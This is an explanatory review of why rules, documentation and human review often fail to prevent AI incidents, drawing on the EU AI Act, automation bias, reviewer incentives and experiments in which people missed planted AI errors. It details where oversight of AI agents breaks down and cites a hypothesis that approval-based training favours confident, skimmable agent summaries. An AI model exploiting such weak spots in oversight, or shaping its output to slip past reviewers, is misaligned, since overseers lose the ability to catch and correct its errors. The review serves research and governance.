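# The limits of policy, documentation and human oversight in preventing AI incidents

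## What policy, documentation and human oversight are meant to do

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that regulate them, try to prevent harm mainly by writing rules, keeping records and assigning people to check what the systems do. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants relied on the same methods long before chatbots existed. AI is a harder case because the systems and their uses keep changing. A developer can replace a model within months, customers find uses for it that nobody tested, and staff take up new tools before their employer has heard of them. The question is whether the safeguards keep pace with these changes, and whether they prevent harm or mostly document it afterwards.

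### Incidents and hazards

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to actual harm. A hazard is an event that could have led to such harm. Both definitions come from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), which Perset and Aranda drafted for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The paper lists four kinds of harm: harm to people's health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Financial loss counts as harm to property. "Use" includes misuse, deliberate or not, so a system that works as its developer intended can still be part of an incident.

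Suppose a hospital's AI tool suggests ten times the right dose of a drug. If a nurse gives the dose and the patient falls ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist notices the mistake first, it is a near miss, which Perset and Aranda class as a hazard (some other bodies count near misses as incidents). An effective safeguard therefore turns would-be incidents into hazards, so the evidence that it works is a record of near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that other high-risk industries record near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

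### Policy

A policy is a written rule about AI, such as an accountancy firm's ban on staff pasting clients' records into a public chatbot.

Policies exist at three levels, which differ mostly in who can enforce them. Laws bind every organisation within their scope, and a public authority can enforce them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The limit drops to 24 hours when somebody is in immediate danger of being killed or badly hurt. A developer's safety framework sets out which dangers the company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Unless a law restricts this, the company applies the framework itself and can rewrite it. An employer's rules of use are the most local and cover which tools staff may use, for which tasks and with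 what data.

The accountancy firm's rule can protect a client only if the accountant knows the rule and knows that it covers the tool they are using. The accountant then has to follow it, even on the evening before a deadline when the chatbot would save two hours. The firm also has to enforce the rule by finding out about breaches and acting on them, which is difficult when it cannot see what employees are doing. An employee with a phone can easily use AI tools at work without the employer's authorisation, a practice often called shadow AI.

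The rule also has to cover the right conduct. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. The firm's ban on pasting records into a chatbot may not cover an agent, because the agent can open the client's file by itself.

### Documentation

Documentation means the records that describe an AI system, the decisions about it and what it did. For example, the manual for a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans might state that the developer tested the tool only on adults.

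That line can protect a child only if it is accurate and describes the version the hospital now runs, which may be a later one with different limits. Somebody at the hospital also has to read it, and that person, or somebody they tell, has to keep the tool from being used on children's scans.

Different documents enter this chain at different moments:

- An impact assessment is a written analysis, made before deployment, of whom a system could harm and how. Its readers are the people deciding whether to go ahead.
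- A model card is a published description of a model, with its intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card gives the same information for a model as deployed. Buyers, researchers and regulators read both.
- A log is a record of what a system did, made automatically as it runs. Engineers read it, as do investigators after something has gone wrong.
- An incident report describes a harm and its likely causes, for an authority or for other organisations that run similar systems.

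A log that people read only after an incident cannot stop that incident, but it can help prevent the next one if it records the right information. Sidhu and colleagues argue that investigators need both technical records (how people interacted with the system, what actions an agent took, how its permissions changed) and organisational ones, such as who approved a change after launch and which safeguards were in place. Ordinary logs contain little organisational information. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient when people and AI do high-risk work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from how people exercised oversight.

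Somebody can also read the logs while the system is running. This is part of post-deployment monitoring, which means continuing to check a system's behaviour and effects once it is in use. The aim is internal detection, where the organisation running the system discovers a failure before outsiders report it. Software does much of the reading because there is too much for people to read, but it misses some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases.

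### Human oversight

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. A reviewer is a person who oversees a particular output or action, such as a radiologist who checks an AI-written scan report before it enters the patient's file.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) insist that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign it to specific people and train them for it. They also hold that reviewers can intervene only if they understand when action is necessary and have enough control to take it. For the radiologist, this means seeing the faulty report, recognising the fault, having the authority to change or reject the report, and using that authority before another doctor acts on it.

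The share of harmful or wrong outputs that a check stops is its catch rate, and the four steps determine it:

catch rate = P(sees) × P(recognises, having seen) × P(has authority, having recognised) × P(acts in time, having authority)

If each of the four steps succeeds nine times in ten, the catch rate is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and about a third of the faulty reports get through. These figures are invented, but they show how a check can be mediocre overall even when every step works well. The success rates of the steps in policy and documentation multiply in the same way.

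Human reviewers may fail to recognize an error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a radiologist may look at a scan that shows bleeding and still agree with the system's finding of "no bleeding".

The effect of human review depends on when it happens. A reviewer can approve every action in advance. AI agents that write software often show an approval prompt, which is a request for a person's permission, before they take an action such as deleting files. A reviewer can also watch the system run and step in when something looks wrong, as a safety driver does in a self-driving car. Or a reviewer can examine results collected over days or weeks and look for patterns that no single case reveals, such as a higher error rate for one group of patients. This aggregate review comes too late for the patients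 already in the data, but it can lead to a retrained system, whereas correcting one patient's report leaves the system unchanged.

Gaube and colleagues use "real-time oversight" for interventions on single outputs and "systemic oversight" for work on the system as a whole. They add "compliance oversight", in which an officer makes sure the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties. They expect serious uses of AI to need all three layers.

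They also distinguish three levels of ambition for human oversight. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder because the person has to notice bad output that the system presents as normal. Synergy is the most demanding because the person has to override the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that the pair does better than either would alone. Poor oversight can be worse than none. Reviewers can introduce errors of their own, and an organisation can make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which Gaube and colleagues describe as an illusion of control.

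### What the EU AI Act and the NIST framework ask for

The European Union's AI Act is a policy that requires both documentation and human oversight. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that covers certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI in certain regulated products. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Most of the duties described below have not yet taken effect. Under amendments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Articles 11, 12, 14 and 26 will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

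Article 11, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and use it to demonstrate compliance to the authorities. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and deployers can spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor operation. For remote biometric identification, the log must also identify the people who verified each result.

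Article 14 covers human oversight and follows the reviewer's four steps fairly closely. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override or decline to use that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a review time per case, and Article 26 expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources.

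Two further articles apply after launch. Article 72 requires the provider to run a monitoring system that collects and analyses performance data for as long as the AI system is in use, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Article 73 requires it to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This is the Act's most direct link between a record and an action, because the provider must then investigate the incident and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes.

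The United States has a well-known voluntary counterpart, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which Tabassi (2023) wrote for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST organises it around four functions. "Govern" means setting up policies, responsibilities and a culture of managing risk, and it applies at every stage. "Map" means working out the context in which a system will operate and what could go wrong there, "measure" means assessing those risks, and "manage" means deciding which to deal with first and acting on them.

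### Three claims to keep apart

An organisation that says its AI is subject to human oversight could be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the safeguard exists, for example that a hospital has a rule requiring a radiologist to check every report. A stronger claim is that people follow it, so that radiologists do open the reports and sometimes change them. The strongest is that it reduces harm, so that fewer patients are harmed than would have been without the check. Each claim needs its own evidence. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns companies preparing for Article 26 that "an organizational chart is not an oversight control". It asks for a named reviewer, a defined trigger for intervening and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong. Even that record would show only that people follow the procedure. Gaube and colleagues use the third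 claim as their standard, judging oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm.

Testing the third claim requires comparing similar settings with and without the safeguard, or the same setting before and after it is introduced. These comparisons are easier to arrange in a laboratory than in a working hospital, and much of the available evidence concerns the weaker claims.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
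|---|---|---|
| Theory | Why a safeguard should work or fail, and under what conditions | Whether real organisations meet those conditions |
| Experiments | Whether a check or document changes people's errors and decisions | Whether people behave the same way in their daily work |
| Audits | Whether a safeguard exists and how complete it is; sometimes whether people follow it | Whether harm fell as a result |
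| Surveys and usage data | Whether people know and follow the rules, with usage data the firmer of the two | Whether breaches led to harm |
| Incident databases | Which harms occurred despite any safeguards | How many harms the safeguards averted |
| Investigations | Which step failed in a particular case | How often that step fails elsewhere |

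## Theory: why safeguards can fall behind the systems they cover

A safeguard can stop working even if nobody changes it. For example, a developer might replace the system a rule was written for, or a reviewer might get worse at the job over time. Lawyers, psychologists and economists have each given reasons to expect this, some of them decades before modern AI.

### The pacing problem

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines the pacing problem as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Lawmakers settle the wording of a rule using what they know about the technology at the time. If the technology and its uses then change faster than lawmakers can amend the rule, it will gradually cover less of what matters, or cover it badly. The same reasoning applies to an employer's rules of use and to a model card, although an organisation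 can revise these more quickly than a parliament can revise a statute.

Legislating earlier does not solve the problem, because of what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma. Governments can still steer a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what its effects will be. By the time they do, it is entrenched and expensive to change.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, looked at technologies from railways to in vitro fertilisation and found four legal problems that recur when technology changes. New conduct may need a law of its own, or it may be unclear whether an existing rule applies. A rule may cover too much or too little, as the accountancy firm's chatbot ban does once staff start using agents. The reason for a rule may also have disappeared. The EU's AI Act could face several of these problems. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's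 AI Act* (2025) traces the Act's risk-based design to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and warns that a definition of AI that looks broad in 2025 may be irrelevant by 2027.

Bennett Moses nevertheless disputes the idea that law always falls behind technology. Statutes are only part of a legal system, and agencies, courts and law reform bodies can adapt the rules as technology changes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues instead that the law must not try to keep up with technology, however fast it moves, and Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, warns that changing the rules for every innovation risks getting governance wrong.

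These replies weaken the claim that law is bound to fail, but they are less useful for prevention, because a court that applies an old rule to a new system usually does so after the harm. To prevent harm, somebody has to notice the change and act on it in time, and delays in both steps can be measured. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI-controlled robots, proposes tracking how late reports arrive and how long institutions take to respond. It also suggests writing triggers for adjustment into the rules. The Regulatory Review similarly recommends that the AI Act include ways to track its effects and adjust it.

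### The ironies of automation

Reviewers can fall behind too. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a study of industrial plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who mainly watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that both jobs become harder as the automation improves.

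Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which deteriorates without use, and an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to act in an emergency doesn't have that time. Emergencies also tend to require unusual actions, so an operator whose skills have declined from lack of practice needs more skill than average.

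Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A more basic problem is that operators face what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" when they must judge the decisions of a computer that a company installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

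In theory, the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on human training. The damage may also be delayed, because the first people to supervise an automated process used to do the work by hand and can rely on what they remember, but their successors never learned to do it.

Bainbridge also suggested remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Alarms could monitor the process, and systems could shut down automatically where that is cheap and safe. On this view, the decline comes from how organisations design the job, and they can slow it if they are willing to pay for these remedies. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, and somebody still has to notice when an alarm stops working.

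*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user is usually also its reviewer, and the agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Users approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting that an agent will do what its plan says, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. They also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skills needed to spot mistakes.

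Mitchell and colleagues add a mechanism that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the agents' actions. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training may favour such summaries, which would make the next review worse. This feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the paper does not measure it.

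The paper also answers three objections:

- People will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise.
- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that people rarely study explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong.
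- Better-aligned systems will need less oversight. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated the advances this would require, and that training on users' preferences rewards fluent, agreeable output even when it encourages overreliance.

The first objection is harder to dismiss than the paper suggests. Part of the paper's evidence is users' own accounts of losing concentration, and the brain recordings it cites come from people writing essays with AI, which is a different task from supervising an agent.

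### The contracting paradox

Even a reviewer who keeps every skill needs the employer to give them a reason to put effort into checking. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, summarises work by Wharton researchers Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. They assume that checking takes effort and that the employer pays for accurate results. When the AI is nearly always right, the results look much the same whether or not the reviewer checked anything.

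Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the mathematics. Let *p* be the probability that the AI makes an error, and *q* the reviewer's catch rate, which rises with effort. An error reaches the final output only if the AI makes it and the reviewer misses it:

final error rate = p × (1 − q)

Suppose a careful check takes effort the reviewer values at €1 and catches every error, while a reviewer who makes no effort catches none. The employer pays the reviewer a fixed sum for each correct output. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of being paid by 10 percentage points, so the payment must be at least €10 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, the payment must be at least €1,000, and the employer would owe it on nearly every output because nearly every output is correct.

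Yin and colleagues prove that under simple schemes like this one, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes, including non-linear bonuses, may slow the growth. But as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the cost still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

Bastani and Cachon predict that firms will respond by delaying adopting better AI, dropping review and accepting occasional failures, or choosing less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

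To keep reviewers attentive when the AI rarely makes errors, Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants rather than how many the AI makes. In their simplest case, the catch rate equals the share of tasks with planted errors multiplied by the value of the bonus. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is worth 10 units, reviewers catch half of the AI's real errors, however rare those are. The bonuses cost an average of a quarter of a unit per task.

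The scheme works only if reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones and the employer knows the correct answers in advance. Bainbridge had advised against artificially raising a machine's failure rate, arguing that operators would stop trusting it. Yin and colleagues use data labelling as their main example, where a planted error wastes a few minutes. A hospital would also have to ensure that no planted error reached a patient.

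The model leaves out professional pride and concern for the people affected. Wharton's article holds that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails, but that is a judgement about people that the mathematics cannot prove. The article also suggests a cheaper remedy, which is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look.

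### Green's critique of mandatory oversight

A requirement for human review could be worse than having no requirement if it persuades people to accept systems they would otherwise reject. Green (2021) makes this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, after examining 41 policy documents from around the world. Green argues that people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes, but that a rule requiring oversight makes everyone behave as if they could. Government agencies then face less scrutiny when they adopt flawed algorithms, and can avoid accountability when those algorithms cause harm.

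The second premise has some support. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article on the psychology of oversight, reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risk. It gives the example of an imaginary diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, supervised by doctors who are right in 80%. Patients may feel reassured, but it is unclear how the doctors would know when to overrule the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025).

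Blame can fall on somebody who had little influence over the result. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that users of AI agents "absorb responsibility for failures shaped elsewhere", and that the companies that build and deploy agents should share that responsibility. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash than participants who had one.

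The main reply is that Green's first premise is too general. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the research as mixed and cites cases where operators did find a machine's errors. It also describes a promising design in which the system proposes a set of answers very likely to include the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the system proceeds alone, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. This made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

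The dispute is largely about what organisations should have to show. Green wants evidence that people can oversee a particular system before a policy relies on them to do it.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a reviewer must meet to be effective. Each can fail in a different way:

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | Example of failure |
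|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would really avert the harm | The stop button does not work, or the organisation ignores objections by default |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to see the risk and choose the right action | An operator has to take over without knowing the current state of the plant |
| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | The job is so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders |
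| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | The employer's pay scheme makes checking a waste of effort |

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. Someone with no real means of intervening therefore isn't an effective reviewer and can't fairly be blamed.

Organisations often assume that the conditions are met. The EDPS's list of "wrong assumptions" includes the beliefs that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.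 Operators who start a job like this with good intentions may not keep them for long.

### Oversight as signal detection

A reviewer can meet all four conditions and still miss errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2025) analyses such cases with signal detection theory, a standard model of how people distinguish a signal from noise. Wrong outputs look more suspicious than correct ones on average, but some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The reviewer objects to any output that looks suspicious enough to cross a threshold.

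The model separates the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones (sensitivity) from the readiness to object (the criterion). Both can be calculated from the catch rate *H* and the false-alarm rate *F*, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer objects to:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher criterion means the reviewer is more reluctant to object.

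Two hypothetical reviewers, Anna and Ben, both have a sensitivity of 2. Anna's criterion is 0, so she catches 84% of wrong outputs and objects to 16% of correct ones. Ben's is 1, so he catches 50% of wrong outputs and objects to about 2% of correct ones. If each reviews 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, Anna catches 84 errors and raises about 1,570 false alarms, while Ben catches 50 errors and raises about 225 false alarms. They are equally good at recognising errors, so a course on recognising errors would not address the difference between them. Ben would need a reason to object more often, such as a manager who does not mind false alarms.

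In signal detection theory, the best threshold for objecting rises as errors become rarer and falls as missed errors become more harmful. A conscientious reviewer should therefore object less as the AI improves, and the share of errors they catch will drop even if they are as attentive as before. The contracting paradox predicts the same drop, but only for reviewers who are trying to save effort.

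A lower catch rate can be a good sign. In the model used by *Beyond AI advice* (2026), when the AI is more accurate than the person, accepting more of its advice improves their joint accuracy. But accuracy counts every error equally, and one missed overdose can matter more than a thousand unnecessary queries. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore treats over-reliance as using too lenient a threshold for accepting the AI's advice, given the stakes. It also warns that a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards them for doubting everything.

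The way an AI system presents its output can also change how much evidence people require before deciding. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that systems that recommend an answer shift this threshold, while systems that help people weigh hypotheses leave it about where it would be without AI.

### How a safer system can cause more harm

Whatever lowers the catch rate, its effect on total harm also depends on how much the system does and how often it goes wrong:

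missed harms = actions × harm rate × (1 − catch rate)

A hypothetical system performs 10,000 actions a month, of which 0.1% would cause harm if nobody stopped them. Reviewers catch 90% of these 10 harmful actions, so one gets through each month.

The developer then releases a version that is ten times safer per action, with a harm rate of 0.01%. Because it is safer, the organisation uses it for ten times as much work, or 100,000 actions a month. There are still 10 potential harms a month. But the reviewers now have ten times as many actions to check and hardly ever find a problem, so their catch rate falls to 20% and 8 of the 10 harms get through.

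The increase depends on both the larger workload and the lower catch rate. If the organisation had kept the new version to 10,000 actions, reviewers would have missed 0.8 harms a month even at the lower catch rate, slightly fewer than before. If they had kept catching 90%, they would have missed only one harm a month despite the larger workload. An organisation that tracks only the harm rate per action would see a tenfold improvement and overlook the rise from one missed harm a month to eight.

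Theory cannot show how large these effects are in practice. The arguments about reviewers are reasons to expect a lower catch rate, but they don't establish whether it would fall from 90% to 20% or only to 85%. At 85%, the new version would let through 1.5 harms a month, rather than the eight it would let through at 20%, while doing ten times as much work. Many organisations would accept that trade, so the case for worrying about human review depends on measured catch rates.

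## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Experiments can measure how many of an AI system's errors reviewers miss, because the experimenters have an answer key and often planted the errors themselves. In daily work the number is unknown, since a missed error usually looks like a correct output. But the experiments are less realistic, because participants usually see far more errors than a good system would make, and nobody is harmed when one gets through.

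### Dangerous commands in approval prompts

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a direct test of approval prompts. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Claude Code is its agent for writing software. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it.

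The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%) and approved the rest. Auto mode, a classifier that checks the agent's actions so that users don't have to approve each one, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Mitchell and colleagues would expect this decline in people who approve one prompt after another. The decline is weaker evidence than the overall figure because it comes from comparing different people. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. Testers who click quickly reach their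 fiftieth prompt sooner, and they may have been careless from the start.

The catch rate among ordinary users could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own code, and programmers might read more carefully when their own projects are at risk. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and more people would presumably have missed subtler ones. Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of prompts, although most of those are probably harmless.

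Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results. The post announces that auto mode will become the default and tells customers that teams using it ship about 25% more code changes. It omits how often the testers and the classifier blocked harmless commands. Without these false-alarm rates, readers cannot tell how much of the classifier's lead comes from recognising danger and how much from blocking commands more readily.

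Even if real users were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands. Yet Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is hard to reconcile with its own experiment unless people read the prompts for such changes much more carefully.

### Wrong marks from a colleague or a machine

Anthropic's testers may have missed the dangerous commands because they barely looked at them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 working teachers in Greece who had the answer in front of them. Each teacher received one student exercise in their own subject, with a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. Every exercise already had an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10.

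The researchers varied two things at random. They told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system. They also varied the direction of the error. In the harsh version four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one:

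grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who left the mark at 5 would have a gap of 3 points in either version.

When the mark was too harsh, the average gap was about 1.4 points if teachers believed a colleague had given it and 1.6 if they believed an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. That estimate is imprecise, but a combined analysis found that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error.

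The size of the gaps is arguably more worrying than the 22%, which has attracted the attention. With a colleague's harsh mark, the average gap was nearly half of what it would have been if every teacher had changed nothing, and with a lenient mark it was nearly two thirds. These teachers left much of the error in place even though they had a checklist and no machine to defer to, and the AI label made this existing weakness somewhat worse.

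The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between these groups are uncertain, but they do not suggest that people who are comfortable with technology make better reviewers. The label also affected teachers even though they were sceptical of AI. Megalokonomou said in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and that most did not want to use it.

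The paper's explanation is that teachers read harshness as a sign of competence. Its statistical analysis attributes about 73% of the label's effect to the grader's perceived ability. This explanation is less secure, because teachers rated ability after they had given their mark. The paper also reports that they rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions, which fits poorly with the explanation.

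The experiment gave each teacher a single exercise, and no real student's mark depended on it. Teachers ordinarily mark without a checklist, often at the end of a long day. Goulas and colleagues point out that such conditions could make teachers rely on the AI more or push them to think for themselves.

### How people can gain on average and still miss errors

Most studies of AI assistance report whether it improves people's decisions. Decisions can improve even when people are poor at catching the AI's errors, and *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) includes enough detail to show why.

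CORA is a system that uses a language model to answer questions about skin conditions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. In the experiment, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

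Chanda and colleagues used two measures to separate good reliance from bad:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases in which the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to CORA's answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept their own answer.

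The physicians scored 64.3% on the first measure and 64.6% on the second. An ideal user of advice would score 100% on both, while someone who copied every answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

The counts in the study imply this breakdown:

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 110 |
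| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians had 171 chances to gain from CORA's advice and only 48 chances to lose by it. The effect on their accuracy was roughly:

change in accuracy = P(physician wrong, CORA right) × AI reliance − P(physician right, CORA wrong) × (1 − self-reliance)

This comes to 12.6 percentage points (14.9 − 2.3). The actual gain was 11.8 points, because the physicians also abandoned six correct answers that CORA had agreed with.

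Nearly all of the gain comes from the first term, which does not depend on catching errors. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so physicians who had copied it every time would have scored 87.5%, five points better than they did, without catching a single error. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could therefore conclude that its doctors were supervising the system well even if they were copying every answer.

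Self-reliance also makes the physicians look better at catching errors than they were, because it leaves out the questions they had got wrong themselves. Those questions matter because a patient who receives the wrong treatment is no better off if the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. CORA gave a wrong answer in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of them, or 34%. In some of the other 61, they may have rejected CORA's answer in favour of a different wrong one.

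The physicians were much more likely to accept CORA's answer when they thought its citations supported it. They adopted correct advice in 76.9% of cases when they judged that at least one passage supported it, compared with 34% when they saw no support. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if a passage seemed to support CORA, compared with 23 of 25 if none did. Some physicians seem to have believed they had checked an answer because it came with a citation.

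This last finding is based on 48 decisions, and the physicians themselves rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. Those who found the answer convincing may have rated the cited passages more generously. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show that the citations caused the deference. It also had no group that reconsidered their answers without AI, and reconsidering alone might account for part of the gain.

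### The effect of wrong advice on experts

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan that tested how wrong AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians, while the rest received recommendations without inserted errors.

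Physicians offered error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered a set containing errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of physicians in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not make physicians immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the training helped, since everyone had it. The 14-point difference combines the effect of receiving wrong advice on three cases with the effect of missing the correct advice that the other physicians received. The trial can't separate the two because it had no group without AI.

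Other studies suggest that wrong AI advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy to well below baseline.

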